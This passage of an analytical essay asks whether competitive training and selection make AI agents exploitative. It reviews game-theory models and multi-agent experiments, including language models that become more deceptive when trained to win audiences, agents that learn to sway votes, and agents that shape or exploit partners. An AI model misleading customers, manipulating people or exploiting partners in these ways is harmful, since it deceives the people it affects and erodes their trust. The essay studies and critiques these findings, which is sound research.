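Extortioners and unconditional cooperators can form a stable mixture, as hawks and doves do. An extortioner gets 3.73 against a cooperator, where another cooperator would get 3. A cooperator gets 1.91 against an extortioner, where another extortioner would get 1. The formula for the stable share gives 0.73/(0.73 + 0.91), so extortioners settle at about 44% of the population. If tit-for-tat players arrive, they get 3 from each other and from the cooperators, and the extortioners lose their advantage as tit-for-tat spreads.

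Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found that extortioners were not the stable outcome in reasonably large evolving populations, but they helped cooperation get started among defectors. An extortioner does no worse than the defectors around it, and a cooperator that meets one gets a payoff of 1.91, compared with 0 against a defector. In very small populations, extortioners did well because outscoring one's opponent matters more there. Scoring agents relative to a single rival favours spite for the same reason. Extortion also succeeded when two separate populations evolved against each other at different speeds, and the slower one benefited. An agent that its owner seldom updates might similarly extort concessions from partners that adapt quickly.

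Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that evolution leads from extortion to generosity in all but very small populations. A generous strategy also fixes the relationship between the two scores, but it accepts more than half of any shortfall from full cooperation. If its partner averages 2.8 instead of the 3 points that full cooperation earns, a generous player with a factor of 2 falls short by twice as much and averages 2.6. A generous player never outscores its partner, but two of them get 3 each, and in a large population that matters more than outscoring individual partners.

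### Agents that pay for their own defections

Guilt is one of the social emotions that Mealey thought primary sociopaths lack. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, tested whether something like guilt can survive among simple software agents that copy their more successful neighbours. In their model, "guilt" means that an agent gives up points after it defects, and may then switch to cooperating. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains that games of this kind represent only players, strategies and payoffs, not feelings. Researchers use them to find when guilty behaviour increases payoffs, and infer from this when the emotion might evolve.

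Agents with non-social guilt penalize themselves whenever they defect, whatever their partner does. Agents with social guilt first check whether their partner also penalizes itself for defecting, and feel no guilt if it does not. Checking also lowers their payoff. Both kinds defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards if they feel guilty.

Suppose two agents play ten rounds. Each time an agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. Penance takes away 2 points, and each check takes away 0.1. The table below shows the total for the agent in each row.

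| | Against social guilt | Against non-social guilt | Against a guilt-free defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social guilt** | 6.9 | 6.9 | −1 |
| **Non-social guilt** | 7 | 7 | −11 |
| **Guilt-free defector** | 0 | 18 | 0 |

An agent with non-social guilt repents after one round and then cooperates nine times with a defector that never repents. An agent with social guilt loses only the payoff it gives up to make its checks, so this type can spread among defectors once it makes up more than about 13% of the population. When no defectors are around, non-social guilt does slightly better because it avoids the loss from checking. The population can therefore cycle from social guilt to non-social guilt, then to defectors, and back to social guilt.

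Cimpeanu and colleagues derive the limits within which social guilt has the advantage. Let γ be the cost of penance, γ<sub>s</sub> the cost of checking, *b* the benefit of cooperation to the partner, *c* its cost to the agent, and Ω the number of rounds. When the two types are equally common, social guilt does better than guilt-free defection if

γ + (Ω + 1)γ<sub>s</sub> < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*).

With the figures above, each penance must deduct more than about 1.01 points and less than 7.9. If it deducts too little, social guilt will lose to agents that do penance after every defection and keep defecting. Over ten rounds, such an agent gets 18 points from an agent with social guilt and does penance ten times. It ends with −2 points if each penance deducts 2, but with 16 if each deducts 0.2. The agent with social guilt can be fooled this way because it checks whether its partner shows remorse,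 not whether its partner behaves better.

Even within these limits, plain cooperators tend to replace agents with social guilt when penance reduces an agent's payoff more than cooperating does, because plain cooperators never have to do penance. Defectors then exploit the plain cooperators. In simulations where any of 100 agents could meet any other, social guilt was most common when penance and cooperating reduced payoffs by about the same amount, and only if checking reduced them very little. Non-social guilt did not survive.

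The results changed when agents dealt only with their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and with the same benefit and cost of cooperation as above, social guilt dominated when penance lowered an agent's payoff by about 1 to 8 and checking lowered it by little or nothing. In networks where a few agents had very many connections, non-social guilt also became common when the benefit of cooperating was doubled. Guilty agents and cooperators formed clusters and played mostly with each other, so defectors had fewer chances to exploit them.

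Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who also studies the evolution of guilt, doubts that this carries over easily to current AI. She told Science News, in *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, that for a chatbot "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". An agent that could display remorse without a penalty would keep all 18 points. Penance could protect trading agents only if it required a loss that others could verify, such as a deposit that the agent forfeits when it breaks an agreement. The simulations also don't show how guilt would arise, since the researchers put it into the starting population.

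Even where social guilt succeeds, it is not much like concern. An agent with social guilt stops caring what it does to a partner as soon as the partner stops doing penance for its own defections, and the agent's own penance doesn't help the victim. Non-social guilt is closer to concern because it doesn't depend on what the partner does, but defectors exploit an agent that has it unless the agent has enough decent neighbours.

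### Conditions that favour or remove exploiters

The thresholds below come from the examples above and would differ with other payoffs, but each should move in the same direction.

| | Exploiters do well if | Exploiters decline if |
|---|---|---|
| **Clashes between exploiters** | They cost little; at *C* ≤ *V*, everyone becomes a hawk | They cost a lot, although a share of *V*/*C* remains |
| **Length of dealings** | Partners meet for two rounds or fewer on average | Partners meet for ten rounds on average and over 1/17 of agents use tit-for-tat |
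| **Identity** | An agent can change its name and partner after every round for free | It must stay for three rounds, or pay more than 2 for a new name |
| **Reputation** | Fewer than 40% of new partners know an agent's record | More than 40% know it and refuse to deal with defectors |
| **Partners' strategies** | Partners cooperate unconditionally, or accept any terms that raise their own score | Partners reciprocate, or refuse unfair terms |
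| **Size of the population** | It is very small, so outscoring one opponent matters | It is large, so scores against one's own kind matter more |
| **Penance** | Agents can fake it, or pay it to partners who never do | It costs more than cooperating, and agents pay it only if their partners do |
| **Contacts** | Anyone can meet anyone | Cooperators deal mostly with one another |

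## What agents learn when rewarded in competition

The strategies in those examples are fixed in advance. An agent trained by reward has to discover its own strategy by trial and error while its rivals do the same, so whether it becomes an exploiter depends partly on which strategies are easy to learn.

### Aggression that earns nothing

In an early demonstration, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents in a simple video game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Agents earned 1 point for each apple they collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. Hitting a rival earned no points, but two hits removed it from the game for a while.

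The agents learned to fire anyway. After 40 million training steps, they fired often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

Suppose one apple grows every five steps and two agents share them equally, so each gets one every ten steps. Removing the rival for 50 steps brings an agent ten apples instead of five. If aiming takes ten steps, the agent gives up one apple to gain five. If the rival is gone for only five steps, the agent gives up one apple to gain half of one. If apples grow faster than both agents can eat them, the agent gains nothing by removing the rival.

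This calculation doesn't require a theory of mind. The agents learned independently, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other was learning. Each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, so it had no reason to spare its rival.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents played wolves hunting prey. If one wolf made a catch while the other was nearby, both were rewarded, and the catcher got a larger reward than it would have alone. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus for teamwork was larger. This was not concern for the other wolf either, since each benefited from having its partner close.

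Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks therefore helped agents learn the harder strategy in each game, whether it was aggressive or cooperative. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because shooting takes time now and brings apples later.

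Crowding can also make agents greedier without any reward. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, simulated thousands of foragers that reproduced if they kept their energy high enough for long enough. Food spread from existing food, so a forager that ate everything nearby destroyed its own supply. Some foragers evolved to wait beside food and eat sparingly. When the researchers put evolved foragers in a small area with plenty of food and let them reproduce, each ate more on average as newcomers appeared, but the group's eating later slowed again.

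An individual forager's network did not change during its life, so its greed was a response to its situation, not something it learned from rewards. Its restraint also emerged without anyone building in concern, but this restraint protected food for the forager and its offspring. The evidence is limited because three of the five simulations collapsed and Hamon and colleagues analysed only one in detail in their main results.

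### Why independent learners end up defecting

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cooperates half the time. Both average 2.25. If only one agent raises its rate of cooperation to 60%, its average falls by 0.15. If both do, each gains 0.19. But an agent that learns independently treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, so it responds only to the loss and learns to cooperate less.

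The agents drift towards mutual defection from any starting point, because defecting always earns more in a single round. Over repeated rounds, cooperating would earn more if the partner reciprocated, but early in training neither agent reciprocates reliably, so neither has much reason to start cooperating.

Language models might avoid this, since they begin with cooperative habits from human text and from developers' training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training several open models in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own results. In the prisoner's dilemma, they renamed the choices A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In every game, the agents' average rewards settled at the level greedy play produces.

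Their second game shows how little an agent may gain from greed. Players divide items that they value differently, and if their requests for an item exceed the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to their request. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. Hats are worth 10 each to Anna and 1 each to Ben, and books are the reverse. A modest player asks only for the items it values highly, while a greedy one asks for everything. The payoffs are as follows (Anna's first).

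| | Ben is modest | Ben is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is modest** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Anna is greedy** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

If Anna is greedy, she gains 5 and Ben loses 50. In a single round, she would refrain if she gave his welfare a weight *w* of more than 0.1, whereas cooperating with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of more than 2/3. Greed in this game is therefore much stronger evidence of missing concern than defection in the prisoner's dilemma, though an agent may have learned to be greedy as a habit that applies only to this game.

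In the third game, agents could exchange messages before making their requests, but they still became greedy. Agents trained this way could also exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which Piche and colleagues had not trained. When that model used little reasoning, it cooperated to its own detriment.

When greedy agents end up in mutual defection, they have no incentive to care about each other, and they also fail to foresee how their behaviour will affect what their partner learns. This lack of foresight makes the agents themselves worse off.

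### Learners that shape their partners

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA, that corrects the second failure. Before changing its strategy, a LOLA agent calculates how the change would alter its partner's next learning step. It then chooses the change that will serve it best after that step.

Suppose that an agent cooperates with probability *a* after its partner cooperates and *b* after its partner defects. By cooperating now, the partner gives up at most 2 points. This raises the agent's probability of cooperating in the next round by *a* − *b*, which gains the partner at least 3(*a* − *b*) points on average. If another round is certain, cooperating is therefore sure to raise the partner's expected score when 3(*a* − *b*) > 2, or *a* − *b* > 2/3. An independent learner has no incentive to create this gap. A LOLA agent can predict that widening it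 will teach the partner to cooperate, which benefits the agent too. The gap is widest when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is tit-for-tat.

LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) concludes that, with the right learning rule, two self-interested agents can reach the best outcome for both without any concern for each other. But *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape a naive partner and need not adapt to being shaped itself.

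An agent that understands how its partner learns can also use that knowledge to exploit the partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners ended up defecting against each other and averaged 1 point a round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a "shaper". The remaining learner updated its strategy after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five such games. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each combination of choices had occurred, so it could learn how its own play changed its partner's over time.

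The shaper was rewarded for its own total score. Accounting for how its partner learned made it more effective, and whether the partner also benefited depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken (a game like hawk-dove), the shaper steered its partner into play it could exploit. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, and in a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the result for both.

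Piche and colleagues used a related method, Advantage Alignment, to train language models that cooperate but resist exploitation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment strengthens them according to

*A*<sub>1</sub> + *wA*<sub>2</sub>,

where *A*<sub>1</sub> is the agent's advantage and *A*<sub>2</sub> its partner's. The weight *w* is a constant multiplied by the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with older rounds counting less. If the constant is 0.2 and recent rounds went 3 points better than expected, *w* is 0.6. If they went 3 points worse, *w* is −0.6. The agent learns to help its partner after things have gone well for it and to harm its partner after they have gone badly.

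The resulting agents earned higher combined payoffs in all three games. When a greedy agent trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents, it could not exploit the copy and learned to cooperate. This is the best result for cooperation among these experiments with language models, but the training requires knowing the partner's rewards, which competing companies have little reason to share. The agent's goodwill also falls short of full concern for its partner, because it depends on how well the agent itself has recently done.

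### Concern as part of the reward

Other researchers have changed what agents want, as Yoshida and Man did when they made one agent's condition depend on another's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. With two players, where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the agent's own reward and *r*<sub>2</sub> the other's, the agent's adjusted reward is

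*r*<sub>1</sub> − α max(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>, 0) − β max(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>, 0).

The α term resembles envy and applies when the agent is behind. The formula then becomes (1 + α)*r*<sub>1</sub> − α*r*<sub>2</sub>, which gives the other agent's reward a negative weight. The β term resembles guilt and applies when the agent is ahead. It gives the other's reward a positive weight, because the formula becomes (1 − β)*r*<sub>1</sub> + β*r*<sub>2</sub>. Hughes and colleagues had the most success with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which correspond to *w* = −0.83 for envy and *w* = 0.05 for guilt, relative to the weight on the agent's own reward. The agents compared running totals of recent rewards, so even a small amount of guilt could build up.

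Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if nobody clears waste from the water supply, and an agent that cleans has less time to eat. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so eating too many destroys the supply. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that ate too many. But the group lost a huge number of points to fines, because each one took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target.

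In a simpler test, one agent could give its own apples to another. Guilty agents did this more often than selfish ones, although it could only leave them with fewer apples. In another test, an agent could remove a richer agent's apples without gaining any, and envious agents did so. Both guilty and envious agents had helped groups cooperate, but only guilt involved concern for others, and only while the agent was ahead.

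The researchers built this concern into the agents and left open whether it could evolve. Agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only when nearly every agent in a group had it. Guilt helped partly because it was immediate, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed it. This suggests that the selfish agents failed partly because they could not connect their actions with much later losses. Better foresight might have helped them even without concern for others.

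Empathic DQN has a built-in way to estimate how others fare and a reason to act on that estimate. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) placed a robot in a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for each step it kept operating, up to 500 steps. When they collided, either could harm the other, depending on their positions. The game ended if the cat harmed the robot, but the robot received no penalty for harming the cat, which was then removed.

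At each step, the program constructs a scene in which the robot and the cat have swapped places. It then uses what the robot has learned from its own experience to estimate how good the cat's position is. The robot learns to choose actions by

β × (its own value) + (1 − β) × (the value of being in the other's place),

where β here measures selfishness. If the robot's position is worth 100 and the cat's would be worth 20, an entirely selfish robot values the situation at 100, and one with β = 0.5 values it at 60.

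More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In a second experiment, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the last. Their shares were most equal when β was 0.5.

Bussmann and colleagues treat understanding another's situation and acting on that understanding as separate problems. The designers gave the robot both the ability to imagine itself in the cat's place and the weight it puts on the cat's interests, so its concern for the cat did not emerge from learning. Steven Byrnes expects that in natural learning, an agent would learn to ignore another's injury after seeing that the injury does not harm the agent itself. This method avoids that correction because the robot uses its own experience to estimate how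 good a situation is for the cat. But the estimate assumes that the cat wants what the robot wants, and they note that a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall, while a cat would not.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The trading agent's rivals can also compete by persuading its customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that language models trained to win over an audience usually became more deceptive or inflammatory. The title refers to giving up good conduct for a competitive advantage.

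Two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two drafts, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The simulated people had short biographies, and one biography was based on Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

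El and Zou tried two training methods. The first taught the model to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it. The second also taught it to predict what each audience member thought of both drafts. GPT-4o then checked messages about sources that the models had not seen in training, and the table gives the percentage GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen: before | Preferred drafts | Drafts and thoughts | Llama: before | Preferred drafts | Drafts and thoughts |
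|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresentation** | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections: populism** | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Social media: unsafe encouragement** | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

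Every rate rose except Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular. The most striking headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's deceptive marketing rose 14%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama three times and found rates between 1.8% and 2.5%, so the rise to 2.6% could easily be noise.

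The summary also wrongly combines results from different training methods and models. The 6.3% increase in sales came from training on preferred drafts alone, while the 14% increase in deceptive marketing came from the other method. For elections, the gain in votes came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen.

Some of the labels are broader than they sound. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any figure that was not in the source, even if the figure was true. It counted phrases such as "fight for the people" as populism, though a candidate can use them honestly. The misrepresentation measure is more relevant to whether competition makes agents psychopathic. In one example, the original model did not mention the material of a watch case, while the trained model called it silicone, which was not in the product description. This could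 mislead a customer even if the model had no aim to deceive.

Results were mixed with a second simulated audience, described only by characteristics such as age and income. On average across both models and both methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19.3%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. But misrepresentation can explain almost none of this advantage. Training raised the share of pitches flagged for misrepresentation by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional flagged pitch went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the model's win rate would rise by 0.16 points, compared with the 5.9 points it gained in the simulation. Most of the gain therefore came from something else, which a seller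 might be able to keep while removing the false claims.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. Training a third group on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change comes from training a model on its own writing. Training a fourth on drafts that the audience chose for accuracy would show whether a different reward prevents the harm.

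These results are evidence that the training lacked an incentive for honesty. The models had the true product descriptions and instructions to respect them, but the reward depended only on which message the audience preferred. Simulated customers never received the product, so they could not complain that it was made of something other than what the message claimed. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have other sources of information, might penalise false claims and reduce the problem. This would discourage lies that people can detect, just as tests in single-agent training discourage the cheating they catch.

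### Whether predicting people better would help

Reward training can improve a model's understanding of others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents trained in games such as Avalon, where players with secret loyalties discuss and vote on whom to trust. The agents became particularly good at working out other players' hidden roles from public discussion and predicting their decisions. They also learned to sway votes when the reward measured their influence. The training gave them no reason to consider whether the players they influenced would benefit.

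El and Zou's second training method offers a rough test of whether such understanding makes a model more considerate. It taught models to predict the audience's thoughts, and on average it made their messages slightly more successful than training on preferred drafts alone. But it did not make the messages more honest. Across the ten comparisons in the table, the second method had a higher rate of flagged messages in six, a lower rate in three and the same rate in one. This is unsurprising, because the simulated customers never learn what the watch case is made of, so they have no objection to "silicone" for the model to predict.

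## What selection does to populations of language-model agents

Selection can act on language-model agents without anyone retraining the model. An agent's strategy and instructions are text, so an owner can copy the text of the agents that earned the most and delete the rest. Researchers have simulated this in games and markets to see which agents take over the population.

### Ten generations of a donor game

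Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents built on the same model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, could give away any part of what it had. The recipient got twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles, and the researchers arranged the pairs so that a recipient could not repay its donor directly. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, and with 10 each if nobody gave anything.

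Generosity can still benefit an agent through its reputation, because a donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a donation game for ten generations, and repeated this five times for each of three models. At the end of each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open with a donation of 20%, and one in the tenth planned to open with 6%. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with 40%, and one in the tenth with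 62%.

Cooperation took off in only three of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. Five runs are too few to establish this, but reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma has a similar threshold.

In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than in the first version, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The Gemini agents' punishments did not even work as spite, because in a group of 12, an agent that spends 1 unit to destroy 2 of a rival's loses about 0.8 units relative to the average of the others.

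Selection for selfishness could explain the decline in GPT-4o agents' donations, but so could the way new agents rewrote their predecessors' advice. New GPT-4o agents were often less generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new Claude agents were often more generous. If a model makes each strategy slightly less generous when rewriting it, donations will fall even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out. They also told the agents that only the best-performing half would survive, and that pressure may have affected the strategies too.

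### Separating selection from rewriting

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues deal with both problems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 one multiplication problem with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their instructions. Nobody told them how the market paid them, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right, so they could not plan around the competition.

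In two markets, each agent started with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not check the answers but charged 1 for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

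The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection probably does not explain the whole 57-point rise in accuracy in the first market. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random, apparently because the model tends to add advice such as working step by step when it rewrites instructions. That 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so its size is uncertain. In the market that charged for tokens, the same tendency partly offset the effect of selection, so accuracy fell by only 27 points from the first round but ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

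Selection was severe. To break even, an agent that faces fines must be right at least 80% of the time, and one that pays for tokens must write 100 or fewer. In both markets, the average agent lost more than 200 in its first round, and at that rate it would have gone bankrupt after about five rounds. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

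Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across all the agents, accuracy and the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.82. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they saved money, and they led to more errors even though no market rewarded wrong answers.

The agents did not deal with one another, so the experiment cannot show whether selection favours exploitation. But the same process could make agents neglect people. If an agent considers how a deal affects bystanders only when it writes out reasoning about them, a market that charges for tokens would favour agents that skip that reasoning. Those agents would lack automatic perspective-taking, even though nobody had rewarded them for harming anyone.

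### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar ran four newer models through a test that Richard Willis and colleagues had designed a year earlier. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds against each other with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

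A Moran process, which models selection in a small population of fixed size, then determined which attitude took over. At each step, one agent copies itself, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until every agent has the same attitude. Because chance plays a part, an attitude with no advantage sometimes wins. In a population of 12 with four agents of each attitude, it would win a third of the time.

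With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies, for example, an aggressive agent in that starting population averages 1.64 points a round against the other 11 agents, and a cooperative agent averages 2.59. So each cooperative agent is about 1.6 times as likely as each aggressive one to make the first copy.

Zúñiga Bolívar prompted the model in three ways: describing the game directly, disguising it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and asking the model to criticise and rewrite its first strategy. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over in 500 runs that started with four agents of each type.

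| | Direct prompt | Disguised game | Rewritten strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The aggressive type always won less often than the 33% expected by chance. The cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type won most often in the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias.

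In all 12 combinations, aggression won more often when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. When eight of the 12 agents were also aggressive at the start, aggression won 52–77% of runs, depending on the combination. A type with no advantage would win 67% of runs from that start, so even under these conditions selection favoured aggression in only three combinations, all with Gemini models.

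"Cooperative bias" is a slightly misleading name, because the researcher assigned the models' attitudes. The result shows that the models' aggressive strategies scored poorly. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs almost never cooperated, and they averaged 1.08 points a round against its cooperative programs, about what a constant defector gets from tit-for-tat in a long game. A model that is better at writing exploitative strategies might get a different result.

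The rewritten strategies support this worry less than they seem to, because Claude's aggressive programs became more successful largely by becoming less aggressive. Rewriting raised their payoff against its cooperative programs from 1.89 to 2.82, and their share of wins from 2% to 23%. But the rewritten programs also cooperated much more, and the gap between the cooperative and aggressive programs' rates of cooperation fell from 56 percentage points to 16.

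The count of 10 in 12 is also fragile. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models, this time with a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini, translating all the strategies into programs. The cooperative type won most often in only 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 with a different translator. Many contests between cooperative and neutral strategies are near-ties, so small changes in the code can decide them. The finding that aggression rarely wins is more robust. The highest share for aggression in these runs, with equal numbers at the start and no mistakes, was 23%.

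### Larger groups

Willis's own group reached a gloomier conclusion with a different game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies that were either selfish or aimed at the collective good. They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran one of these strategies in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, users compared earnings with a random peer and tended to copy the model and attitude of a peer who had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up poorer.

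One of the three games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all contribute, each gets 2, and if none do, each gets 1. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back 0.5 of its own point and loses the other 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03 and loses about 0.97.

Retaliation is also less useful in a large group. The players saw only how many others had contributed in the previous round, not which ones. A player that stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also punishes 62 others, whereas tit-for-tat in the two-player prisoner's dilemma punishes only the defector.

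Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the form of selection explains the difference between the two sets of results. The games probably explain much of it, because reciprocators played 1,000 rounds with an identifiable partner in the first game and 20 rounds in an anonymous crowd in the second.

Selfish play in the large groups is fairly weak evidence of callousness. An agent that gives every other player's welfare a weight of *w* contributes in a group of 4 if *w* is above 1/3, but in a group of 64 only if *w* is above about 0.49. So a moderately considerate agent would contribute in the small group but not in the large one.

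### Agents that read each other's programs

Unlike people, software agents could make their intentions readable by publishing their code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. An agent could then refuse to cooperate with any program that would exploit it, without having to be betrayed first.

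Agents built on the model Kimi K2 each had one of three goals. Plain maximisers tried to score as many points as possible. Cooperative maximisers tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive maximisers were free to mislead their opponents. The agents were paired and wrote programs to play two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In each of ten stages, they wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

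Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to calculate which type would spread. Replicator dynamics treats the population as so large that chance plays no part. If *x* is a type's share of the population, *f* its average payoff and *F* the average payoff of the whole population, its share changes at the rate

*x*(*f* − *F*).

A type's share of the population therefore grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The outcome can depend on the starting shares, which determine whether tit-for-tat players or constant defectors take over in long games.

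The agents' prisoner's dilemma also had two stable outcomes, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive maximisers. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers eliminated both other types, whatever the starting mixture.

The stability of the deceptive type is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent whose goal allows deception may still mostly reciprocate. Programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler over the ten stages, as agents discovered that variants of tit-for-tat were hard to beat. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but they did not score much better than the agents they played.

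The Coin Game result is closer to what psychopathy by default would require. Plain maximisers, which were told neither to exploit nor to be considerate, displaced agents that tried to avoid exploitation. But they also displaced agents that were allowed to deceive, so selection favoured indifference over both scruples and deception. The evidence comes from one model and ten runs of each pairing. The replicator calculation also used fixed average payoffs, so no new kind of program could appear during the simulated evolution.

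### Rules that make cooperation pay

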